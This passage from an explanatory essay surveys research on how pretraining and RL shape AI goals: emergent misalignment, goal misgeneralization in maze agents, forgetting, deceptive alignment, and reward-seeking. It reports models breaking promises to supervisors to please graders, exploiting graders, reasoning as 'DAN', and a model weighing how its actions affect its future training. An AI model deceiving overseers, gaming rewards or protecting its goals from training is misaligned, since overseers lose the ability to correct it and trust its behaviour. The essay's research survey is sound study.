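OLMo-2-32B allows a finer comparison because separate checkpoints are available for each stage of training. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) used these checkpoints to find out when a model's choices start to depend on valence, the positive or negative quality of a state. They calculated a valence vector from passages about states such as contentment and dread. The model then wrote several descriptions of two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2".

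Next, they ran the finished text through the model again, adding the valence vector only to the turns about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking the model which zone to continue in. The visible text was identical in every condition, so any effect on the choice had to come from what the model had stored while processing it. The model favored zones it had processed with positive valence and avoided those it had processed with negative valence, and both effects grew with stronger steering.

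Valence had almost no effect on the choice in the base model and only a small effect after SFT. The effect emerged mainly during DPO. Learning to follow instructions does not seem to explain this change, since the SFT model could already follow them. The valence directions hardly changed from the base model through SFT and DPO. Prediction had apparently formed the representation, and preference tuning then made choices depend on it.

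This is some of the best evidence for separating the formation of a value-laden concept from its use. But DPO trains the model on a fixed set of answers rather than its own attempts, so RL might have had a different effect. Berg and Kaiser also traced the stages in only one family of models, and the effect wasn't robust in two of the seven finished models they tested.

It also isn't clear that the choice reflects a concern with the model's own state. The effect was about as large when the same passages described another person's visit, and the model's predictions about what someone new to both zones would choose shifted just as much. The model seems to have learned that a zone was good or bad for anyone.

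### Bad advice and the toxic persona

Training can also reuse a whole character learned in pretraining. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced this effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

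To find out what had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for some of its pretraining data. Of its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning and tested them by steering. The feature with the strongest effect responded mostly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

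Wang and colleagues propose that playing such a character makes bad car advice more likely, so strengthening the character reduces the training loss and also brings out the rest of the character's behavior. After a model had learned to write insecure code, fine-tuning it on correct code removed nearly all of the misbehavior within 35 steps of four examples each. Such a quick reversal is easier to explain if the earlier training had changed how much the model relied on an existing character than if it had built a new one.

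However, the choice of dictionary favors this conclusion. An autoencoder trained on pretraining data can describe a change only in terms of features that the data already activated, so it would miss a feature that fine-tuning had created. The steering results show that an old feature has much of the effect, but they don't rule out new features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses a related worry, that researchers find such features only by looking at models that are already misaligned. It takes the persona directions from a model before any misaligned version exists and uses random sets of directions of the same size as controls.

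Most of this evidence comes from imitation. To test the effect of reward, Wang and colleagues used graders that rewarded inaccurate answers to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a "helpful-only" version of it that had no safety training. The models became broadly misaligned, and in their written reasoning they sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN", a character people use to get around a model's safety training. Models rewarded for accurate answers mentioned other personas much less often.

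Wang and colleagues argue that if a signal as sparse as a single score can produce broad misalignment, that behavior must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Like the earlier 20-bit estimate, this argument is suggestive but not decisive, because thousands of scores can together carry a lot of information, and most of these models were trained until their reward was close to the maximum. The personas that appear in the models' reasoning are more direct evidence of reuse, since a score for inaccuracy carries no information about a character called DAN. But the feature analysis covered the fine-tuned GPT-4o models and not these RL runs, so it is uncertain whether reward acted through the same toxic persona feature.

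The RL runs also caused more misalignment in the helpful-only model than in the safety-trained one, but imitation did not produce this difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more in RL because the model learns from its own answers. If so, reward can most easily reinforce characters that the model already sometimes plays, and safety training before RL may make some of them harder to reach without removing them from the network.

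## What keeps a concept in the network after pretraining ends

Turner and Lang were discussing an agent that keeps learning to predict while it earns reward. Most language models stop training on general text before RL begins, so Lang's explanation that a concept stays because it helps with prediction no longer applies to them. In these models, a concept of harm survives either because reward or another part of the training objective maintains it, or because nothing disturbs it.

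### Reward, decay, interference and KL penalties

Take again the agent that approaches a diamond or leaves it alone. Suppose that approaching earns 1 and leaving earns 0, and that only the diamond feature affects the choice, with a strength of 1 and a weight w of 2. The agent then approaches with probability p = 0.88. Averaged over both actions, the reward signal derived earlier becomes

p(1 − p)w

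which is about 0.21. If something halves the feature's strength, p falls to 0.73 and the signal rises to 0.39, so reward pushes back harder. For a feature that the policy ignores, w and the signal are both 0.

Weight decay shrinks both kinds of feature, but very slowly at the settings used for fine-tuning. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a learning rate of 0.000005 and a decay coefficient of 0.01 for RL. At each step, decay shrinks a weight by the product of the two, or one part in 20 million. The paper's longest RL run was 200 steps, which would remove 0.001% of a weight that gradients didn't maintain. At the same settings, 200,000 steps would remove about 1%.

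Interference, the side effect of updates aimed at other features, can change a weight far more than decay does. The optimizer moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so 200 steps can move it by up to 0.001. For a weight of 0.02, that is 5%, or 5,000 times as much as decay removes. The weight would move that far only if every update pushed it in the same direction, and if the directions were random, it would typically move about 0.35%.

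Developers often add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before RL. KL divergence measures the gap between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match. In the two-way choice, a penalty with coefficient β sends the feature the signal

−βp(1 − p)(z − z_ref)w

where z is the current logit and z_ref the reference model's. This signal also contains w, so the penalty doesn't directly protect a feature that the policy ignores. With the diamond feature at half strength and β at 0.005, the value Elcock and colleagues used, the signal is about 0.002.

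| | Feature the policy reads | Feature the policy ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal at full and half strength | 0.21 and 0.39 | 0 and 0 |
| KL signal at full and half strength | 0 and 0.002 | 0 and 0 |
| Weight decay over 200 steps | Removes 0.001% | Removes 0.001% |
| Interference | Can damage it, but reward then pushes back | Can damage it, and nothing pushes back |

In a language model, a KL penalty protects more concepts than reward does. For example, a concept of politeness might change the wording of a math solution but not whether the answer is right. The penalty would then help preserve the concept, and reward would not. But both are computed only on the training prompts. If a concept of harm is never active on math problems, neither one maintains it during training on math, even if the model relies on it elsewhere.

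Similar damage and repair affect a model's ability to solve whole problems. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GRPO. When every answer to a problem is correct, none scores above the average, so there is no reward signal from that problem, but updates from other problems still change the shared weights. In 1,275 checks of problems the model had earlier solved on every attempt, it failed at least once in 269 (21%). Some of these failures were probably due to chance, since a model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 66% chance of solving it eight times out of eight, and a 34% chance of failing at least once in the next eight. However, Qin and colleagues also compared immediate and delayed review of the same problems from a shared checkpoint, and the gap in retention grew with the delay, which chance would not explain.

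Once the model starts to fail on a problem, that problem produces a reward signal again, and training can repair the damage. Losing an unused concept causes no failures, so it produces no such signal.

### The Cambridge study of alignment drift

Elcock and colleagues measured how training a model on one task affects the rest of its behavior. They trained copies of four Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on math or programming problems using SFT or RLVR. They then tested 15 dimensions of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and power-seeking.

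| Change from the starting model | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute shift (percentage points) | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Results that clearly shifted | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Results equivalent to the start, within 5 points | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

The remaining results were inconclusive. SFT improved about as many results as it worsened, with changes ranging from −26 to +18 points. All three clear shifts under RLVR occurred in Llama 3.1 8B, which became better at resisting jailbreaks and less likely to endorse stereotypes, but hallucinated more.

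To see whether the models' concepts had changed too, Elcock and colleagues examined seven: refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility, self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each one, they averaged the activations over examples with and without the behavior, and compared the distance between the two averages before and after training:

‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ after / ‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ before

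A ratio below 1 means the model separates the two kinds of example less widely. SFT reduced the ratio for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, and left stereotypes and coordination fairly stable. RLVR largely preserved the distances. Across models and checkpoints, changes in distance correlated with changes in behavior for all seven concepts, with absolute correlations from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking. A larger update could have produced both changes, so these correlations don't show that the change in the concept caused the change in behavior.

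The distance can also shrink without the model losing the concept. In one model trained on math by SFT with a weak KL penalty, the refusal ratio was 0.87, meaning the averages of the two kinds of example were 13% closer. A probe could probably still tell the two kinds apart, unless the examples had also spread out around each average, which the ratio doesn't measure.

Stronger KL penalties reduced the drift under SFT. Elcock and colleagues tested this on two models, and the mean shift fell from 4.68 points without a penalty to 4.26 with a coefficient of 0.05, 3.80 with 0.1 and 2.29 with 0.5. The refusal ratio also recovered from 0.87 to 0.92. However, the penalty undid some beneficial changes too, because it pulls the model toward its starting point whether a change was good or bad.

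A coefficient of 0.05 helped SFT so little that a coefficient of 0.005 probably doesn't explain why the RLVR runs were stable, although the two aren't strictly comparable because GRPO rescales its rewards. Some of the difference between the methods may come from the size of the updates. SFT used a learning rate two to four times as high and took more than twice as many steps, so even allowing for its falling learning rate, it could move a weight roughly two to five times as far.

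All four models were already aligned when the study began, so it is better evidence about alignment training than about pretraining. The rewards covered only math and code, which put little pressure on the models to change how they represented refusal or power-seeking. Rewarding answers that users liked could affect a concept such as sycophancy much more directly. The study also used only one training run per setting, and the RL runs were short, at 150 to 200 steps.

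### Why RL tends to forget less than SFT

RL runs with no KL penalty and no weight decay also preserve most of a model's prior knowledge. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model this way on math, science questions and tool use. As RL improved performance on the new task, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. SFT also improved performance on the new task, but scores on unrelated tests fell sharply.

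They also measured whether the trained models still treated the same random Wikipedia paragraphs as similar to one another. On a scale where 1 means no change from the base model, the score was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. The RL runs used no predictive training or KL penalty to maintain the representations, and most of the paragraphs were unrelated to the reward. This is good evidence that much of a network's knowledge survives RL through inertia, at least in short runs. But a single concept could be lost without much change in the overall similarity score.

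Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it has just generated. Suppose a model asked for 2 + 2 writes "4" 50% of the time, "four" 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. RL can remove the wrong answers and keep the ratio of the correct ones, giving 83% and 17%. The KL divergence from the original model is then ln(1/0.6) = 0.51. SFT on a teacher that always writes "four" moves that answer toward 100%, where the divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward reaches the fully correct policy with the smallest divergence from the starting model.

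In their experiments, the divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. SFT on answers chosen to minimize this divergence caused even less forgetting than RL. The protection therefore seems to come more from the answers a model trains on than from reward itself.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also attribute RL's lower forgetting to on-policy data. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on a test of general knowledge, SFT lowered its average score on other tests, including two of safety, by 38.5 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.2 points. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. SFT caused far less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. They also found, contrary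 to *RL's Razor*, that divergence from the initial model did not always predict forgetting.

A further puzzle is how imitating correct answers could damage anything. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, study a simple model that chooses among answers, several of which are correct but differ in style. If π(a) is the probability of answer a, R(a) its reward and R̄ the average reward, each update changes the answer's score on that prompt in proportion to

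SFT: 1 − π(a) for the teacher's answer, −π(a) for every other answer

RL: π(a)(R(a) − R̄)

Suppose a model gives "4" and "four" a probability of 30% each, and two wrong answers 20% each. If the teacher writes "four", SFT raises its score by 0.7 and lowers the score of "4" by 0.3, although both are correct. RL raises both scores by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so it adds no preference between them. Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a style preference learned through SFT carries over to prompts from an earlier task and causes wrong answers there. RL causes no such errors if it starts from the same model, which has no preference among styles.

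RL's advantage doesn't make it immune to forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, ranging from medical questions to financial charts. RL caused severe forgetting of the earlier tasks. The usual KL penalty did not prevent this and made the new tasks harder to learn. Luo and colleagues argue that the penalty is measured on the wrong prompts, because it limits changes on the current task while the forgetting occurs on earlier ones. They prove that the drop in expected reward on the previous task is at most

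B√(HD/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the previous task's data. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 limits the drop to 10 percentage points, while a divergence of 0.01 allows a drop of 100. The forgotten skills were ones the models had only recently improved through RL, and concepts that pretraining reinforced across billions of sentences may be more robust.

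Long runs also make it harder to keep a model close to its starting point. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that any fixed limit on a model's drift from human language also limits the reward it can earn, and that the minimum drift grows without bound as reward approaches its maximum. That drift can occur entirely in the model's final answers, so even very large drift doesn't show that the model has lost its concepts.

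None of these experiments followed an unused concept through a long RL run both with and without continued training on prediction. Still, evidence from short runs suggests that concepts often persist even when neither prediction nor reward reinforces them.

### Losing influence without losing the concept

In Liang and colleagues' theorem, the model forgets even though its features never change. Training alters only the weights that turn features into answers, so the model makes mistakes on the earlier task while still having the information it needs. Larger models may forget in a similar way, since Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining restored abilities that seemed lost.

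Lang raised this possibility for the diamond agent. He considered a simplified network without memory, in which each shard bids for actions:

action probabilities = softmax(Σ sᵢ(o) bᵢ(o))

Here o is what the agent observes, bᵢ(o) lists the scores that shard i would give each action, and sᵢ(o) is how strongly the shard is active, from 0 to 1. The softmax function turns the total scores into probabilities.

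Lang saw two ways the agent could learn if it started training on mazes. The diamond shard could learn to solve them, or it could weaken in mazes while a new shard took over. He thought the second might be easier if the diamond shard was already so complicated that it was hard to attach more behavior to it. If this happened in enough tasks, the diamond shard could eventually lose all its influence.

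Suppose that at some junction the diamond shard scores left 2 points above right, and a maze shard scores right 3 points above left. If the diamond shard has strength 1 and the maze shard has strength 0.1, left's total weighted score is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 points higher than right's, and the agent goes left 85% of the time. If rewards for going right swap the two strengths, left's total is 2.8 points lower, and the agent goes left 6% of the time. The diamond shard's scores, and the diamond concept they depend on, can stay exactly the same.

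The drop in the shard's strength also reduces the effect of reward on the concept. The signal that reaches the shard's scores is proportional to the shard's strength, so a given error in the agent's choice changes the scores a tenth as much at a strength of 0.1 as at a strength of 1. Reward is then less likely to distort the diamond concept in mazes, but it also does less to maintain the concept.

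Turner did not share Lang's intuition about complicated shards, but he agreed that the diamond shard could lose influence in some way. He expected this to be a matter of degree, and pointed out that people who try a fun new activity don't usually lose their other important values. He had said earlier that an agent could have shards for games that were active when the diamond shard was not, and would still make diamonds.

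The comparison with people is weak evidence about a network trained by policy gradient. The design of Turner's tasks supports his answer better. Every task ends with a diamond, so the diamond shard will often favor the moves that earn reward, and training will weaken it mainly where it favors the wrong moves. If later tasks had no diamonds, the shard could lose influence much faster. A developer who only probed for the diamond concept would see no change. To detect the loss, they would have to test how much the agent's choices still depended on the concept.

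## What decides which concept a goal attaches to

An agent that has only ever found cheese near the top right corner of a maze earns the same reward whether it pursues the cheese or the corner. As with the diamonds and blue walls, something other than reward must determine which one the agent pursues, such as which concept the network learns more easily or learns first.

### Cheese or the corner

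Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in this situation. The agent sees the whole maze as a small image and moves one square at a time. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. An agent trained with the cheese always in the corner went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese scattered over a larger region were more likely to go for it in new places, but they still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

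Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It had trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They ran it in about 5,200 new mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the agent had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the top right corner. It reached the cheese in 71% of them. In most of the others it went to the corner, and in a few to neither.

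Three distances in the maze predicted with 82% accuracy whether the agent would go to the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps between them. For a given number of steps, straight-line distance doesn't affect how soon the reward arrives, so the agent was not simply choosing the quickest route to cheese. Cheese that looked closer influenced the agent more, much as shard theory would predict.

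A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations covering the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels track the cheese. To test them, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mostly, but not only, by carrying the cheese's location.

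Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value also often sent the agent toward the corresponding part of the maze without any retraining, though some squares were hard to steer it to. On a measure that averages the probability of each move along the direct route, editing one channel scored 0.65 and editing all 11 scored 0.70. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network probably has other circuits that track cheese.

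Another experiment helps to separate the concept from the goal. Mini and colleagues subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this difference from the network's activations as it ran, the agent mostly ignored the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. The difference therefore looks more like a signal that cheese is at a certain spot, which the agent can already see, than a measure of how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese. Adding such a measure should have strengthened the attraction. If the difference does signal the cheese's presence, the goal is attached to the concept in the later weights that turn this signal into moves.

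The size of the training region probably explains why this agent had a goal involving cheese at all. If the cheese is always on the same square, the best move never depends on seeing it. With a 5 × 5 region, heading for the corner gets the agent most of the way, but it needs to see the cheese for the last few steps. Training on reward produced two goals that never conflicted during training, so it didn't determine how the agent should choose between them.

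### Why the unintended concept can win

Langosco and colleagues call the corner-seeking behavior goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) defines it as behavior that maximizes the intended reward R only in the training environments but maximizes some other reward R′ in both the training and the new environments.

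A formula from Langosco and colleagues shows why watching the agent in training can't reveal which reward it is. If τ is the path the agent takes, an observer's belief about its objective should be

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) P(R)

When the cheese is always in the corner, every path that reaches it is equally likely under "get the cheese" and "go to the corner", so watching more training episodes doesn't change an observer's odds on the two objectives. The reward similarly doesn't favor either goal, so which one the network learns depends on its built-in tendency to learn some features more easily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn an unintended goal when that goal depends on simpler features or when the agent encounters it more often than the real reward.

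Their other experiments illustrate both possibilities. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so its goal had attached to color more than to shape. A second agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

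In the game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level ran past coins placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The agent's actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, moving right for the actor and a particular location for the critic. Even in an agent this simple, the parts need not all share one goal.

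*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) emphasizes that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In one example, an agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed every episode. The agent followed another player along the wrong route and kept following it while receiving negative rewards.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers agents that plan with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is biased, a world model that predicts more accurately can make the agent's behavior worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong goal. The key-collecting agent, for instance, would collect useless keys more efficiently.

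*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent with the wrong goal can come close to the highest possible average reward if situations that separate that goal from the intended one are rare enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 of every 100 training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 9.9 out of 10, so correcting its goal would gain only 0.1. The paper proposes training the agent to minimize its largest regret over all mazes instead, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it earned. The agent's regret is the full 10 in the maze where the cheese is elsewhere, so that maze would get as much weight as if every maze were like it. The paper proves that an agent close to optimal by this standard can't have misgeneralized in this way. The method still needs training to produce some mazes that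 separate the goals, and developers can't always tell which distinctions will matter later.

The field also has no agreed threshold for failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues require an agent to earn low reward before its behavior counts as goal misgeneralization, but do not formally define "low."

### Three relations between a goal and the training objective

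The maze agent had no information about its own training. A more capable model might have some, and could use it to do what training rewards. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four coauthors, distinguishes three cases. In the first, internalization, training changes the weights until they specify the goal directly. In the second, corrigible modeling, the model learns a concept such as "what humans value" as part of its world model, and training makes its objective point to that concept. In the third, deceptive modeling, the model has the same concept but a different goal, and it pursues the training objective only so that training won't change its goal.

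Suppose developers reward a household robot for putting cups where the owner wants them, and the owner always wants them on the left shelf. A robot of the first kind has the goal of putting cups on the left shelf. One of the second kind has the goal of doing what the owner wants, and one of the third kind wants something else and puts the cups away to avoid retraining. If the owner starts to prefer the right shelf, the first robot keeps using the left one. The other two switch, and they behave differently from each other only once the third no longer expects retraining.

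*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* uses an analogy from Christianity. Jesus shares God's aims, Martin Luther studies the Bible to find out what they are, and Blaise Pascal obeys in the hope of going to heaven.

One reader questioned the distinction, arguing that every goal is both represented inside the agent and about something outside it. That is true of all three robots, but they differ in how the location of the cups affects their decisions. It does so through weight changes in the first robot and through what the robot learns about the owner in the other two. Turner's diamond agent falls between the first two cases. Its goal would refer to a concept in its world model, but that concept is diamonds, so the goal would not change if its developers started to want rubies.

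### Showing an agent its own reward

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) proposed a way to tell internalization from modeling. An agent trains with the reward from its previous step included in its observations. After training, the experimenter changes the displayed reward and checks which reward the agent pursues. The agent should have a memory so it can keep track of its total reward. Hubinger also suggested comparing this agent with one that never sees its reward and one that sees the reward for each possible action before acting.

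| After the displayed reward changes, the agent | What this would suggest |
|---|---|
| Pursues the old reward | The goal is in the weights |
| Pursues neither very well | The goal is in the weights, and the new display confuses the agent |
| Pursues the new reward | The goal refers to the displayed reward |

The third result would not distinguish corrigible from deceptive modeling, since either kind of agent would follow the new reward while it expected training to continue.

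The outcome would also depend heavily on how the agent trained. If cheese always earned 10, the agent could ignore the display without losing reward, and the theory of value equivalence gives no reason to expect the agent to use it. An agent would need to read the display to do well only if the rewarded object changed from episode to episode. The result might therefore mostly reflect how varied the training rewards were, but it would still identify the conditions under which reward produces each kind of goal.

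Nobody appears to have published a direct run of Hubinger's experiment. The sphere-visiting agent did not change its behavior when it received negative rewards, which hints at internalization, but nobody altered a displayed reward to see whether the agent would follow it.

A recent experiment on language models comes closer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The researchers changed those beliefs instead of a displayed number. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on artificial documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other set the two preferences are swapped. The researchers kept these claims out of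 the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

They applied this to checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model can finish its work only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| How often the model broke its promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | 40% | 87% |
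| Documents say the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during RL. In 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely to follow the grader's preferred style, such as double quotation marks, when users or developers preferred another. The size of the effect changed comparatively little when neither competing preference belonged to a grader. RL therefore increased the influence of graders in particular, which is hard to explain if RL only made the model better at following preferences it had read about.

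This resembles the third result in Hubinger's test. The late checkpoint's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. The method also separates the contributions of prediction and reward unusually well, because learning the documents is predictive training and the documents describe preferences without demonstrating any behavior. The model acquired its belief about the grader through prediction, and how much that belief mattered depended on how much RL the model had been through.

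Fine-tuning on documents might also have changed the models in other ways. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the study, says the team never broadly compared the models' behavior on unrelated tasks before and after this training. It also says the results fit both a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else, though it describes the first as more likely for current models. To tell them apart, it proposes changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals. This should affect the model's behavior only if it wants approval as a means to something else.

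### When the labels are wrong

A grader's mistakes can also make the concept of the grader compete with the intended concept. A commenter on Turner's diamond proposal argued that if people sometimes reward the agent wrongly, a concept of how they assign rewards will predict reward better than the concept of a diamond does. The agent would then be rewarded for following the first concept whenever the two disagree, so that concept should eventually control its behavior.

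Turner replied that the agent would already have the diamond concept from its earlier predictive training, but would never have seen anyone label its behavior. The rewards come from perhaps 50 to 1,000 occasions early in RL when people watch whether the agent approaches an object. He saw no reason for updates to build a new concept of labeling when they could use the existing diamond concept. He could accept an occasional mistaken reward because he did not need the agent to care only about diamonds.

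The commenter answered that the agent doesn't have to model the whole labeling process, because any simple, regular mistake is enough. The commenter added that the intended goal is more complicated than Turner suggested. An agent may have the concept of a diamond but still have to build the concept of approaching or producing one out of parts. Turner agreed that feedback on the agent's actual behavior has to be good, but he thought his approach at least avoided the harder problem of designing a reward that correctly judges every plan an agent could imagine.

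The update formula partly supports both sides. Suppose the labelers always mistake one kind of cut glass for diamond, so approaching it earns a reward of 1 and leaving it earns 0. The average push toward approaching the glass is then p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent approaches. If the agent is undecided, this is 0.25. If a diamond concept already leads it to approach the glass only 2% of the time, the push is about 0.02, because the agent rarely collects the mistaken reward. A concept that gains control early can therefore keep that control for some time. But the push never reaches zero, and it grows as the agent approaches the glass more often, so long training would still favor the labelers' mistake.

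Turner's reply is weaker for language models, because they already learn about graders and their common mistakes in pretraining. Results from the o3 checkpoints suggest that reward can make a model rely more on its beliefs about a grader, although the experiment doesn't show whether grading errors caused the increase.

### What a model understands before it has goals

Turner's optimistic scenario depends on the agent learning about diamonds, then acquiring a goal involving them, and only then finding out that it is in training.

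*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* reaches a pessimistic conclusion from similar premises. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.) It assumes that a powerful model pursues some goal, and that early in training this goal only roughly matches the training objective. Improving the match soon brings little benefit. For example, if the two agree in 99% of cases, only the remaining 1% can correct the goal. Learning more about the world continues to improve performance, so the model may come to understand its training before its goal matches the objective. It can then do what training rewards in order to keep its existing goal, which removes the training pressure to change that goal.

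The essay calls this a sequencing problem. A model needs a good understanding of the world or of the training objective before it can share that objective or have a goal that points to it. By then it also has roughly what it needs to deceive. The essay illustrates this with four curves for a model's knowledge, power and goals. In them, deception becomes possible at step 125, well before the model's goal points reliably to the training objective. The curves are invented, so they show only that this order is possible.

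The essay also considers two ways the argument could fail. First, if an agent rewarded for picking apples actually wants round red things, developers can add red ornaments and tomatoes to its training to keep a strong signal for correcting the goal. The essay's response is that a deceptive model would pass these tests too. Second, a model might care only about the current episode, in which case it would gain nothing from protecting its goals for later.

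To protect its goals, a deceptive model has to consider how its behavior will affect its training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a current language model, sometimes does this without prompting. In transcripts from standard evaluations at Apollo Research, the model occasionally reasoned that its outputs might be used for training, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It took this into account when deciding what to do, even in environments that mentioned neither training nor future models.

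In the examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, so these are not cases of deceptive modeling. But the same reasoning could preserve a bad goal just as well. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about evaluation during RL. If they are right, a habit of thinking about what earns reward developed into thinking about how reward changes the model.

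Such reasoning would make the order of learning more important, because whichever goal came first could influence the training meant to correct it. Language models don't follow either of the orders described above, because they learn about honesty and about graders in the same stage, before RL begins. This gives some reason for hope, since the intended concepts are available when RL starts and the model may not yet have a lasting goal to protect. A more pessimistic reading is that the concept of the grader is also available then, and predicts reward at least as well.

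Developers can try to influence which of these concepts reward attaches to. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that they want whatever earns reward, so a model that exploits a flaw in the grader does not also learn to disregard its developers. Højmark and colleagues say this can reduce the harm, but models may still generalize badly. They also found that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its graders shifted its behavior toward a grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

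Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that developers choose in advance a relatively safe motive for reward hacking to reinforce. Developers could then satisfy that motive once the model is in use, leaving its better motives in control. This works only if some of the better motives survive RL, and Redwood Research is unsure whether the spillway motive would displace them completely.

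## How much of a language model's values pretraining supplies

People often write about love and freedom, so any large language model has concepts of both. Two models can share these concepts and still rank them differently when asked what matters most. In the earlier formula, the models would have similar features f(x) but different weights w. Pretraining could form the features while a later stage sets the weights, or pretraining could largely determine both.

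Most of the evidence concerns expressed preferences, such as which word a model ranks highest or which side it takes on immigration. These preferences may have little effect on how the model carries out tasks. Some recent experiments measured both preferences and behavior on tasks, and sometimes the two did not match.

### Love, freedom and the choice of base model

People can't score every answer that a language model gives during RL, so developers often train a reward model to do it. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers usually start from an existing language model and train it on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. If r₁ is the score of the preferred answer and r₂ the score of the other, the standard training method raises

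p = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

which is the probability that the reward model gives to the choice people actually made.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. They used 54 prompts, half variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing. They compared how highly the models scored words from a dictionary compiled by psychologists, which sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family").

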